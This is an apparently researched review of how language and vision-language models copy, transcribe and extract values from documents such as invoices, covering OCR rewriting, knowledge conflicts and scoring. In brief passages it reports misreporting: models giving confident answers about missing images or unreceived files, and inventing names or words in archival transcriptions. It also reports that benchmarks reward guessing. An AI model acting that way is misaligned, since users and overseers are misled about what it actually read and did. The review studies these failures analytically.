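A model can also copy by pointing to a token in its input instead of choosing one from its whole vocabulary. Researchers built such pointer networks in 2015, but transformers, whose attention can already retrieve any earlier token, largely replaced them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that after retrieving a token, an ordinary model still has to turn what it retrieved into a choice from its whole vocabulary.

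Their design keeps the ordinary output and adds a copy head, which gives a probability to each earlier position. The probability of copying a token is the sum over all the positions where that token occurs. The final prediction mixes the two:

p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

The model computes a new λ at each step. Suppose it has written "Jon" and must next produce the "h" of "Jonhson". If the ordinary output gives "h" a probability of 0.05, the copy head gives it 0.9 and λ is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73. The design makes the unusual spelling easier to reproduce, but the model could still write "Johnson" if λ were low after "Jo".

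Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When a sequence of random tokens appeared twice, models with the copy head and full attention predicted the second occurrence almost perfectly. On the longest sequences, which were 2,048 tokens including the repeat, an ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess. In another test, the models had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The copy head raised accuracy only from 49.7% to 54.8% in models with full attention, but from 14.3% to 99.4% in models whose ordinary attention could reach only the last 256 tokens.

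A pointer doesn't automatically solve the problem of repeated letters. The copy head uses the same network's activations to choose a position, so if they don't encode how far the copy has got, it can point to the wrong letter or fail to stop. The decoder of Semin and colleagues has a similar limit. It blocks any text that is not in the source, but if the source has a run of 300 b's, it won't block a run of 250, because the shorter run is part of the longer one.

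### Letting a program do the copying

A model can avoid writing out the sensor readings by writing a program that opens the file, splits the text at the commas and saves the result as a list. The program is the same length for 500 values as for 200, and ordinary software copies every character exactly.

Writing code does not help if the model has to type the data into it. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write Python programs that included every number from a list. Each number had about 28 digits. With 100 numbers, 41% of the programs contained them all. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 programs did, and the best attempt at 500 contained 271 of them.

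Small error rates add up over such lists. If a model copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get all 100 right in 90% of attempts but all 500 right in only 61%. The actual results were much worse. Haque and colleagues attribute this to models losing track of which numbers they have already written. They also note that a limit on output length could explain why the best attempts stopped near the halfway point. Gradually losing track does not easily explain why over half the programs for 500 numbers contained none of them.

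Haque and colleagues recommend leaving the data in an external file and checking it with a checksum, a short value computed from the data that will almost certainly change if any character does. For an invoice, a model could tell a program which line or characters contain the supplier's name. The program would then return "Jonhson Tools Ltd" with its misspelling intact. This prevents copying errors, but the model could still point to the wrong value, such as the customer's name. The program also needs text to work on, so some system must first transcribe a scanned invoice.

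## Whether models transcribe what a page shows

A scanned invoice is an image. Either a conventional OCR program converts it to text for an LLM, or a vision-language model reads it directly. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which converts the page into a sequence of vectors (image tokens), and a language model, which writes text from them one token at a time. A text prompt already contains the tokens of "Jonhson" for the model to copy, but with an image the model has to work out the letters from their shapes, and its prior can change the name at this step too.

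### A legible misspelling

The supplier's name on the example invoice is legible, so if a model writes "Johnson", its prior has overridden what the page shows. "Johnson" would be a sensible guess if the scan were too blurred to read. The invoice works as a substitution test, though the substitution came from the supplier rather than from a tester.

Lee, Ak and colleagues ran such a test in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), using 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took ordinary web text, changed about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as clean, legible pages. In English, one version scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Another swapped in similar-looking letters ("stsndord"), and a third swapped in random ones ("xkpmewqi"). The researchers asked 15 systems to extract the text, without mentioning errors, and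 compared the output with the altered text.

The main measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. On the altered English pages, it rose by less than 0.8 percentage points for the two conventional programs, Tesseract and docTR, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR, and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose ones. The order was broadly similar in Chinese and Korean, but Tesseract already got 40% of words wrong on unaltered Korean pages, so its result there means little.

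Lee and colleagues then counted how many of each system's errors on scrambled English words restored the usual spelling. The share was 0% for the conventional programs and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B. These are shares of the errors, although the study sometimes describes them as shares of all scrambled words. Most scrambled words came out as printed. Multiplying a system's error rate on scrambled words by the share of those errors that restored the usual spelling gives the share of all scrambled words it restored.

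| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the usual spelling | All scrambled words restored | Unchanged words wrong on the same pages | Words wrong on unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
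| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The most important result in the table is from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose generative model. It copied more than 99% of the scrambled words exactly and restored none, though it presumably knows English spelling at least as well as the small open models do. Next-token prediction therefore does not inevitably lead to rewriting. Lee and colleagues could not say why Gemini did so well because they had no access to its internals. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters did not improve steadily as they grew. Gemini was less consistent in Korean, where its word error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

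The last two columns suggest that a few damaged words cause errors elsewhere on the page. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unchanged words was 7.3 times its rate on unaltered pages, the largest increase among the general-purpose models. For olmOCR-2-7B, the error rate on unchanged words was about nine times its rate on unaltered pages.

The errors may spread less than they appear to. In a separate test, where Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word, it got only 69% of scrambled words exactly right, compared with 96% in the whole-page test. If the lower figure also held for whole pages, the scrambled words themselves would account for well over half of the extra errors. The two tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the finding that errors spread, but one typing error on an invoice won't necessarily make the model misread the rest.

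### What decides between the page and the prior

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to the strength of each system's language prior, but they did not measure it. Gemini fits this explanation badly, and so does olmOCR, a specialised model that should have a weaker prior than the general-purpose ones but whose errors were restorations most often. The Bayesian account from the cipher tests offers another explanation, which is that even a strong prior has little effect if the model reads the letters precisely enough.

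Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how DeepSeek-OCR transcribes misspelled words. The model can compress a page into more or fewer image tokens, so they could vary how much visual detail it received. They swapped two letters in 10% of the words on 112 English pages. Precision fell by 9.9 points with the fewest image tokens and by 4.2 points with the most. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already". When the researchers fully shuffled the letters of "repeated" into "eepetadr", it wrote "expected".

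DeepSeek-OCR's precision on pages of random letters was 20% with the fewest image tokens and 62% with the most. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system, scored 90%, about five points below its result on ordinary text. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy at high compression comes from guessing. The random pages are weaker evidence for this than the misspelled words, because DeepSeek-OCR did not replace the random strings with real words. It turned "EYuoV qUtjpy" into "E'vuol u'qtippy", which looks more like a poor reading than a guess at English.

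Lee and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B to find out why it corrects misspelled words when transcribing them. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. The model gave the usual spelling for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with letters replaced by similar-looking ones. It never did so for random strings, which are not close to any real word. At several of its 36 layers, the model attended more to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled normally, so it was not overlooking the damage. The amount of attention did not predict which words it would rewrite.

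The similarity of the model's activations for the normal and altered versions of a word predicted whether the model would rewrite it. Just before the answer, these activations were almost identical through layer 12 and then diverged. Lee and colleagues sorted the scrambled words by how similar the two versions were at the last layer. Of the 20 words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the most similar quarter. They conclude that rewriting happens when the alteration barely changes the model's representation. But the last layer comes immediately before the output, so a model about to write "problem" will have activations there like those for "problem". Without an intervention, the result is much better evidence of when the model has settled on the usual spelling than of why.

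The model also rewrote short scrambled words more often than long ones. It rewrote 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven and none of the longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff, but only 20 rewritten words support it. "Jonhson" has seven letters, but it differs from the usual spelling by a single swap, a milder change than many of the scrambles, so the model might correct it more than 3% of the time.

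Changing the prior itself would be a more direct test, and Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *LINGUDISTILL*. Training a language model on images tends to weaken its command of language. They restored that command in a model with 460 million parameters by training it to imitate the original text-only model on language-heavy examples. They compared the result with a version trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without imitation.

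The model with the stronger prior did better on science questions than the comparison model and read ordinary printed text about as well, getting 133 of 150 samples right against 137. But it failed on 11 of 50 nonsense strings, while the comparison model failed on four. It turned "PEAEC" into "peace", though some of its other errors were not real words. It also got only 84 of 200 questions about fields in receipts and forms right, compared with 147 for the comparison model. Sometimes it gave a value from a neighbouring field, and sometimes it rounded, returning 5 for 5.04. Irawan and colleagues trained each version only once, and only at this small size, but the result supports a causal link between a stronger prior and less exact copying.

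### Wrong words that still depend on the image

The scrambled Greek pages that raised LightOnOCR's error rate so much more than Kraken's were part of a test by Karamolegkou and colleagues that also covered Arabic. The researchers redistributed the letters of each sentence among its words, keeping the word lengths the same. In both languages, the median increase in character error rate, in percentage points, was larger for each of the five vision-language models than for either conventional system.

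| Systems | Greek, letters rearranged | Arabic, letters rearranged | Greek, words reordered | Arabic, words reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.7 |
| Kraken and Tesseract | 2.8 and 6.1 | 2.5 and 5.7 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.0 and −0.4 |

Reordering whole words made little difference, but strange spellings gave the models much more trouble. When they misread a word on a real scan, they were also more likely to produce another real word. In Arabic, the vision-language models did this in 45% of their misreadings, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract.

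A real but incorrect word in a transcription does not prove that the model ignored the page and guessed. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the gain from the source on errors in the real scans, not on the altered pages, and their results suggest that such guessing explains only some of the errors. In Greek, the gain was low for olmOCR's wrong words but not for Qwen3-VL-8B's. In Arabic, whole-word mistakes had a lower median gain than smaller misreadings in all three models tested, but the medians still ranged from 1.5 to 3.5, which means the image had made a typical wrong token between about 4 and 34 times as probable.

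### Attempts to prevent rewriting

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues warned two Qwen models that the page might contain typing errors and asked them to transcribe it exactly. This cut the extra errors caused by scrambling from 2.0 to 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.5 to 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. Both models did slightly worse on unaltered pages. Also turning on reasoning made little further difference, and neither model wrote much reasoning.

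Karamolegkou and colleagues tried five methods that require no retraining. One of them, M3ID, adjusts each token's score at every step:

adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

This favours tokens with a high gain, so it should reduce guessing. It lowered the median character error rate of the two general-purpose Qwen models in Greek, by 1.1 and 1.7 points, but raised it in Arabic, by 7.8 and 2.9 points. A similar method, VCD, which compares the page with a noisy copy of itself, helped the same models in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek.

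The other methods were no more dependable. Blocking tokens outside the Greek script raised error rates by 12 to 75 points. Discarding overlong outputs did not lower any system's median error rate. When a language model corrected the transcriptions without seeing the page, four of seven systems improved in Greek and six of seven got worse in Arabic. All these results are for accuracy on real scans, so they don't show whether any of the methods would preserve a name like "Jonhson".

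Instructions also failed in an archive where exact transcription matters because historians and human-rights investigators use the pages as evidence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The prompt told models to preserve the spelling and invent nothing. With reasoning on, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7%, against 5.7% for docTR, the best conventional program. Yet it corrected the misspelled "avejas" (bees) and left "permamentes" (permanent) as it was. This inconsistency makes the transcript harder to use than one with every spelling modernised, because a historian cannot tell whether a given spelling comes from the typist or the model.

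In worse errors, models added names to clearly legible lists and replaced people and countries with different ones. Most also wrote plausible words for unreadable patches, although they were prompted to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which is good evidence that the words did not come from the page. Gardella and colleagues give examples but do not count each type of error, so their study does not show how common these errors are.

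### When correction is wanted

Many users would welcome corrected spelling in a transcription. Someone searching medieval letters for "through" does not want to try every historical spelling, and *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an atlas of late medieval English that records more than 500 of them. Knowledge of language can also correct recognition errors. According to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), earlier work on German city directories got the character error rate below 1% by giving the correcting model the page image along with the first transcription.

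A model's knowledge of language can make a transcription more accurate overall while changing some of the words a scholar cares about. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen vision-language model with TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. They had trained both to keep the original spelling. Qwen got 0.6% of characters wrong and TrOCR 1.1%, but Qwen also changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced". Vesalainen and colleagues think the lower error rate may justify using such a model even for demanding editorial work, provided that editors know what to look for. That seems right for a searchable library, where a modernised spelling does little harm, but researchers studying eighteenth-century spelling would need to check the transcription against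 the page.

Correction is also unwelcome when the reader needs to see the writer's mistakes. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, collected handwriting that includes pupils' compositions and mathematics answers, and kept the pupils' errors in the reference transcripts. Two large vision-language models sometimes corrected the errors as they transcribed. A teacher marking those transcripts would give credit for work the pupil had got wrong. Legal evidence and medical records raise the same problem, since a reader may need to know exactly what somebody wrote.

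Codes and reference numbers have no usual spelling for a model to restore, but it can still misread them. Lee and colleagues asked systems to extract ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. Among models that read the pages directly, F1 ranged from 35% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 94% for Qwen3.5-4B. F1 was 96% when docTR, a conventional OCR system, transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes from the text. Claude is a much stronger model than the ones that worked alone, so the higher score may not be due to conventional OCR.

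On the example invoice, "Jonhson" is probably a typing error for "Johnson", but it could also be the correct name of a different company or a fraudster's imitation of a known supplier. Software can compare the printed name with the supplier list and suggest a correction for a clerk to accept or reject. But if the model has already changed the spelling during transcription, the software will find an exact match and the clerk will have no reason to check the name.

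## What models do when a document contradicts their knowledge or gives no answer

A famous company's invoice may give the address the company moved to last month, while a model has learned the old one. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they usually study it by putting a false statement before a question, as in the test that used the statement that French is the official language of Brazil. A faithful answer follows the false statement.

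### Why studies of conflicting documents disagree

Longpre and colleagues (2021) established an approach called entity substitution, in which they took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a different name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the seven models in that study ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. It also reports that when Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, the models followed about 96% of them.

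Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so a text that credits another director with *The Dark Knight* might still describe Christopher Nolan's career. A passage written from scratch has no such inconsistencies. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the evidence, and the two studies are also three years apart and used different models.

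In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. When they replaced the sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim, all 31 models favoured the false answer more, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. But the passage's coherence may not fully explain the rise. In one model from the older Pythia family, inserting an unrelated text about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered that share in several newer models.

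The number of sources also affects how often models answer from memory. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models received 50 to 100 retrieved passages and gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. But when passages contradict one another, models tend to follow the one that agrees with what they learned in training.

A model can also follow a document because it knows nothing that conflicts with it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models gave the memorised answer more often, but some smaller ones could not name the author of a single book in the test without help. Their agreement with a false claim about an author is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a claim that contradicted what they knew.

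### Answering first, and being told which source to use

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came after a false sentence stating, for example, that David Nutter directed *Supercock*, an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views.

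| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

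When the instruction was instead to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. An extraction prompt is an instruction of this kind, so these results are evidence against the concern that a current model will replace a clearly stated value with one learned in training. They also count against the claim that models output whatever their training made most likely, because the same model, given the same false sentence, changed its answer depending on which source the prompt specified.

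The results from models that had already given an answer support the view that reliance on the source is a matter of degree. For each increase in a subject's page views by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a model would follow the false sentence fell by 31% to 40%. Gemini's decline was too small to be sure of. DeepSeek's figures were low partly because a quarter of its answers in this version matched neither the document nor its memory.

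GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single prompt stated what the model had said before, but only 84.0% of the time when that earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a supplier and then uploads the supplier's invoice to the same chat may therefore get values that are less faithful to the invoice than if they had started a new chat.

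The near-perfect figures may not hold for invoices. Without any document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct knowledge to set aside. The false sentences also gave the answer in almost the same words as the question, while an invoice may give an address in small print beside two other addresses. Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A few of the cases where Llama didn't follow the document involved claims like this.

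Fame may not be the best predictor of which values a model will resist. Augenstein reports that facts that change over time, or that people dispute, were harder to override with a document than facts that never change, and that this predicted resistance better than fame did. This is a problem for extraction, because people often process documents to find out what has changed. Jeripity Venkata tested for a similar effect, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata knowledge base, and found none after controlling for fame. But the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and an edit to the entry rarely meant that the fact had changed.

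### Hints in the prompt

An extraction prompt can contain the user's claims as well as the document. If a clerk writes "this should be the Johnson Tools invoice" above an invoice, the model has to weigh the clerk's remark, the invoice and its own knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families in this kind of situation. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics, with prompts that included a right or wrong answer attributed to a user, a document or both.

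In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, the document's claim influenced the model more than the user's claim did. Post-training strengthened this preference in the Llama and Qwen3 families. The average difference was modest, though, so a clerk's hint could still affect what a model extracts when a value is hard to read.

Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable". When a model's own answer was wrong and a source gave the right one, the model adopted the source's answer 78% to 90% of the time on average. When its own answer was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Following the source this readily is a weakness in a system that answers questions, but it is mostly a strength in extraction, because an accountant wants the total that the supplier printed, even if the model would have given a different one.

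### Heads that favour memory or context

Some researchers have looked for the components that determine whether a model uses the prompt or its parametric knowledge when the two conflict. Jeripity Venkata cites Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that some attention heads (memory heads) mainly bring in parametric knowledge, while others (context heads) mainly bring in information from the prompt. If these roles were fixed, a developer could make a model more faithful to the prompt by disabling the memory heads.

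Li and co-authors (2025), who created the ParaConflict question set, found that an attention head can switch from favouring memory to favouring context when the conflict changes slightly. They also found that the combined effect of several interventions was not the sum of their separate effects. Fouilhé and colleagues used questions from ParaConflict but examined the network's layers instead of its heads. They found that the scores of the true and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

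Replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of..." could change the share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more. Further training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory but made one version of Ministral-3 rely on it more. A measurement of how often a model follows the document therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a company that rewords its prompt should repeat the test.

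### Memorised facts in extraction tests

Extraction tests often use documents older than the models being tested. If a model learned a document's facts in training, it can get some values right without taking them from the document, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new documents.

Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, tried to measure this with two sets of facts. They started from YAGO, a large knowledge base in which each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date, such as a footballer joining a club on a particular day. One set came from 2022. The other consisted of 4,209 plausible events for 2026 that a forecasting program invented, so no model could have learned them. The researchers matched the two sets for types of fact and times of year, and used an LLM to write short news items stating the facts in each.

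The tested system, EDC (Extract, Define, Canonicalize), prompts a language model to list the facts in a text, then matches each relation to a name from a fixed list. Amalvy and Huang used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the extraction step, and also tested Mistral-7B without the rest of EDC. The scores below are F1 under the strictest matching rule.

| Text contains | System | 2022 facts | Invented 2026 facts |
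|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | EDC | 72.90 | 70.08 |
| One fact | Mistral-7B alone | 67.87 | 61.88 |
| Two to four facts | EDC | 85.29 | 84.30 |
| Two to four facts | Mistral-7B alone | 84.15 | 83.01 |

EDC scored 2.8 points lower on the new facts when each text contained one fact, and 1.0 point lower when each contained several. These drops are small compared with the remaining score of 70. Because the events had never happened, the model could only have found the correct values in the text, so even a weak model was extracting nearly all the values it appeared to extract.

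Dates explain part of the drop. When Amalvy and Huang moved the 2022 events to 2026 without changing anything else, Mistral-7B's score on single facts fell by 2.0 points. Moving the invented events back to 2022 raised it by 2.8. With the year held constant, Mistral-7B's gap was about 3 to 4 points instead of 6. Memory may not explain all of the remaining gap. A forecast can pair a player with an unlikely club, and a model might find that odd pairing harder to extract even if it had never learned where the player really went. The test cannot separate this effect from memory. Newer models have memorised far more but also read better, so their gap could be larger or smaller.

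### When a whole process breaks the usual pattern

The tests so far used documents with one wrong or new fact, but a document can also arrange ordinary facts in an unusual way. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models from 2024 and 2025 to turn accounts of business processes into formal process models, diagrams that show which step follows which. For each of four processes, including the handling of sales orders and complaints, they made one version with the steps reversed and another with the step names shuffled. The reversed sales process begins with sending the customer a confirmation and ends with the customer's first inquiry.

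The models received each process either as a written description or as a summary of an event log, the record that software keeps of completed steps. Kourani and colleagues compared each output with the standard, reversed and shuffled versions of the process. They counted an output as a hallucination driven by the model's knowledge if the model was given an atypical process but its output most resembled the standard one. Each type of input had 80 atypical cases.

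| Input | Usual prompt | Prompt to ignore background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 of 80 (34%) | 13 of 80 (16%) |
| Event log | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 80 (13%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the effect most clearly. On written descriptions, its output scored 0.80 for similarity to the source when the process was standard, 0.33 when it was reversed and 0.11 when it was shuffled. When it was given the log of the reversed sales process, its output matched the standard process perfectly on the similarity measure, whether or not the prompt told it to ignore its prior knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did much better with that instruction, scoring 0.79 on reversed logs and 0.78 on shuffled ones. Larger models were not consistently more faithful to the source.

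The task may explain why these results are much worse than those for single false facts. The prompt listed every step name, so a model could produce a believable process, with nothing missing or misspelled, by putting the names in their usual order. To be faithful, it had to take every connection between the steps from the source. The same risk exists wherever values usually relate to one another in a particular way, as line items and totals do.

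The experiment is harsh in one respect, because a person given a sales process that ended with the customer's inquiry might well assume that someone had reversed the list by mistake. But a person would probably ask, whereas the models returned the standard order without comment. Companies do have processes that depart from the textbook, and analysts are often looking for those departures.

### Questions about images that are not there

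The empty purchase-order box on the example invoice contradicts nothing and gives no reason to prefer one number over another, so any number the model writes must come from its prior. But the box can make a blank more likely than any number. Suppose 49 out of 50 invoices from similar suppliers have a purchase-order number. The prior odds of a number are then 49 to 1, and the evidence from the box has to outweigh them. A clean, empty box should do so easily, but one with a stray pen mark may not, and a file that failed to load provides no evidence.

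To test what models do when the material they are asked about is missing, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and asked the questions anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from users' requests and rewarding the model when it admitted that it could not do the task.

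The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the next two versions, separating prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", from prompts with looser rules.

| Model | Strict output rules | Looser output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI published the o3 and GPT-5 results without this division, so the 9% may not be comparable with the later figures. The two comparable columns for GPT-5.2 differ by 35 points. OpenAI says the model prioritized following the format over declining to answer. Over the same period, the rate at which the model misrepresented its work in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a general improvement in honesty did not carry over to this case.

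Extraction prompts often have strict output rules. If a schema requires a number for the total and does not allow a blank, a model that receives an empty file can follow the schema only by inventing a total. Allowing a blank, or adding a field for reporting a missing document, lets the model follow the schema without inventing a total. The model may still not use these options, since GPT-5.2 answered more than half of the questions even under the looser rules.

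OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions a related weakness in health conversations, where GPT-5.4 asked for further information less often than GPT-5.2 did, including when something important might be missing.

Files also go missing in ordinary use, as when ChatGPT praised essays it had never retrieved. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Anthropic's Claude, lists some of the causes. An upload fails, a link leads to a login page, a scanned PDF contains no text, or software cuts off a long file at a length limit. If the surrounding software passes on no error message, the model has only the prompt and perhaps a filename to work from. A program can check for an empty file before it calls the model, which is more reliable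 than relying on the model to report the problem.

Test scores may not show that a model is answering without its source. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which models reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy on medical image benchmarks without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outscored both the leading models and radiologists on that benchmark. The questions evidently revealed much of the answer, so a hospital that chose a system by this ranking would learn little about how well it reads X-rays.

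### Scores that reward guessing

Models often guess when they don't know something, and a likely reason is that tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made this argument in 2025, and Tom's Guide summarises it in *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times*. Most benchmarks and leaderboards give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors. Developers who train models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

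Hetzscholdt's essay repeats an example from OpenAI that uses a set of short factual questions. The last column adds what the models would have scored per 100 questions if one point had been deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. These questions test recall from memory, with no document to read, so the figures do not predict how often either model would invent a value for an empty box on an invoice.

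Extraction scores have a milder form of the same problem. F1 does penalise wrong values, because they lower precision, but not enough to discourage guessing. If T is the number of right values in the output, P the number of values in the output and G the number in the source, then

F1 = 2T ÷ (P + G)

Adding one more value that has a probability p of being right changes the F1, on average, to 2(T + p) ÷ (P + G + 1). This is higher than the old F1 whenever p is greater than T ÷ (P + G), which is half the old F1. A model with an F1 of 74% gains on average from any guess with more than a 37% chance of being right. For a weaker model with an F1 of 40%, a one-in-four chance is enough. Some scoring programs skip every field that is blank in the answer key, so inventing a purchase-order number for such a field does not lower the score.

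A different penalty changes the best policy. If a right value earns one point, a blank earns none and a wrong value loses c points, filling in the field pays only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With c = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure. The right c depends on the work. Suppose a clerk needs ten times as long to correct a false purchase-order number as to look up a missing one. Compared with a blank, a wrong number then adds the time of nine look-ups and a right number saves the time of one, so c is 9. The company should prefer a model that leaves the box empty unless it is at least 90% sure of the number, even if that model has a lower F1.

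## Normalising values and reasoning over them

The example invoice is dated 03/04/2026, and the schema asks for an ISO date. The right answer is either 2026-04-03 or 2026-03-04, and neither string is on the page. A model therefore can't produce it by copying alone, and a program can't verify it by searching the invoice. The substitution test still works. Changing the printed date to 17/09/2026 should change the output to 2026-09-17.

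### When reading is not enough

The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. Of the 365 dates in a year, 132 are ambiguous in this way because the day and month are different numbers no higher than 12. Another 12, such as 05/05/2026, mean the same in both countries, and the remaining 221 have only one possible reading because the day is higher than 12. A system that reads the month first whenever it can would therefore still get 64% of British dates right.

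The rest of the invoice may show which reading is correct. For example, if it allows 30 days for payment and gives the due date as 03/05/2026, the supplier must put the day first, because 3 May is 30 days after 3 April, whereas March 5 is one day after March 4. If nothing on the page settles the matter, the company has to tell the model which convention applies or let it return a query.

The total also needs an instruction, because "total" could mean the figure the supplier printed or the sum of the line items.

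| On the invoice | Instruction | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | Suppliers write the day first | 2026-04-03 |
| 03/04/2026 | Suppliers write the month first | 2026-03-04 |
| 03/04/2026, with no other evidence | None | A query |
| Total of 1,010.00, line items that add up to 1,100.00 | Give the total as printed | 1,010.00 |
| Total of 1,010.00, line items that add up to 1,100.00 | Give the sum of the line items | 1,100.00 |

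The dates and amounts in the last column count as extraction because they would change if the source changed. But a model could read every character correctly and still return the wrong date or amount.

Software can check an ISO date by converting it back to the printed format and searching the page for the result. This detects a wrong digit but not a misread order of day and month, because 03/04/2026 is both 2026-04-03 written day first and 2026-03-04 written month first.

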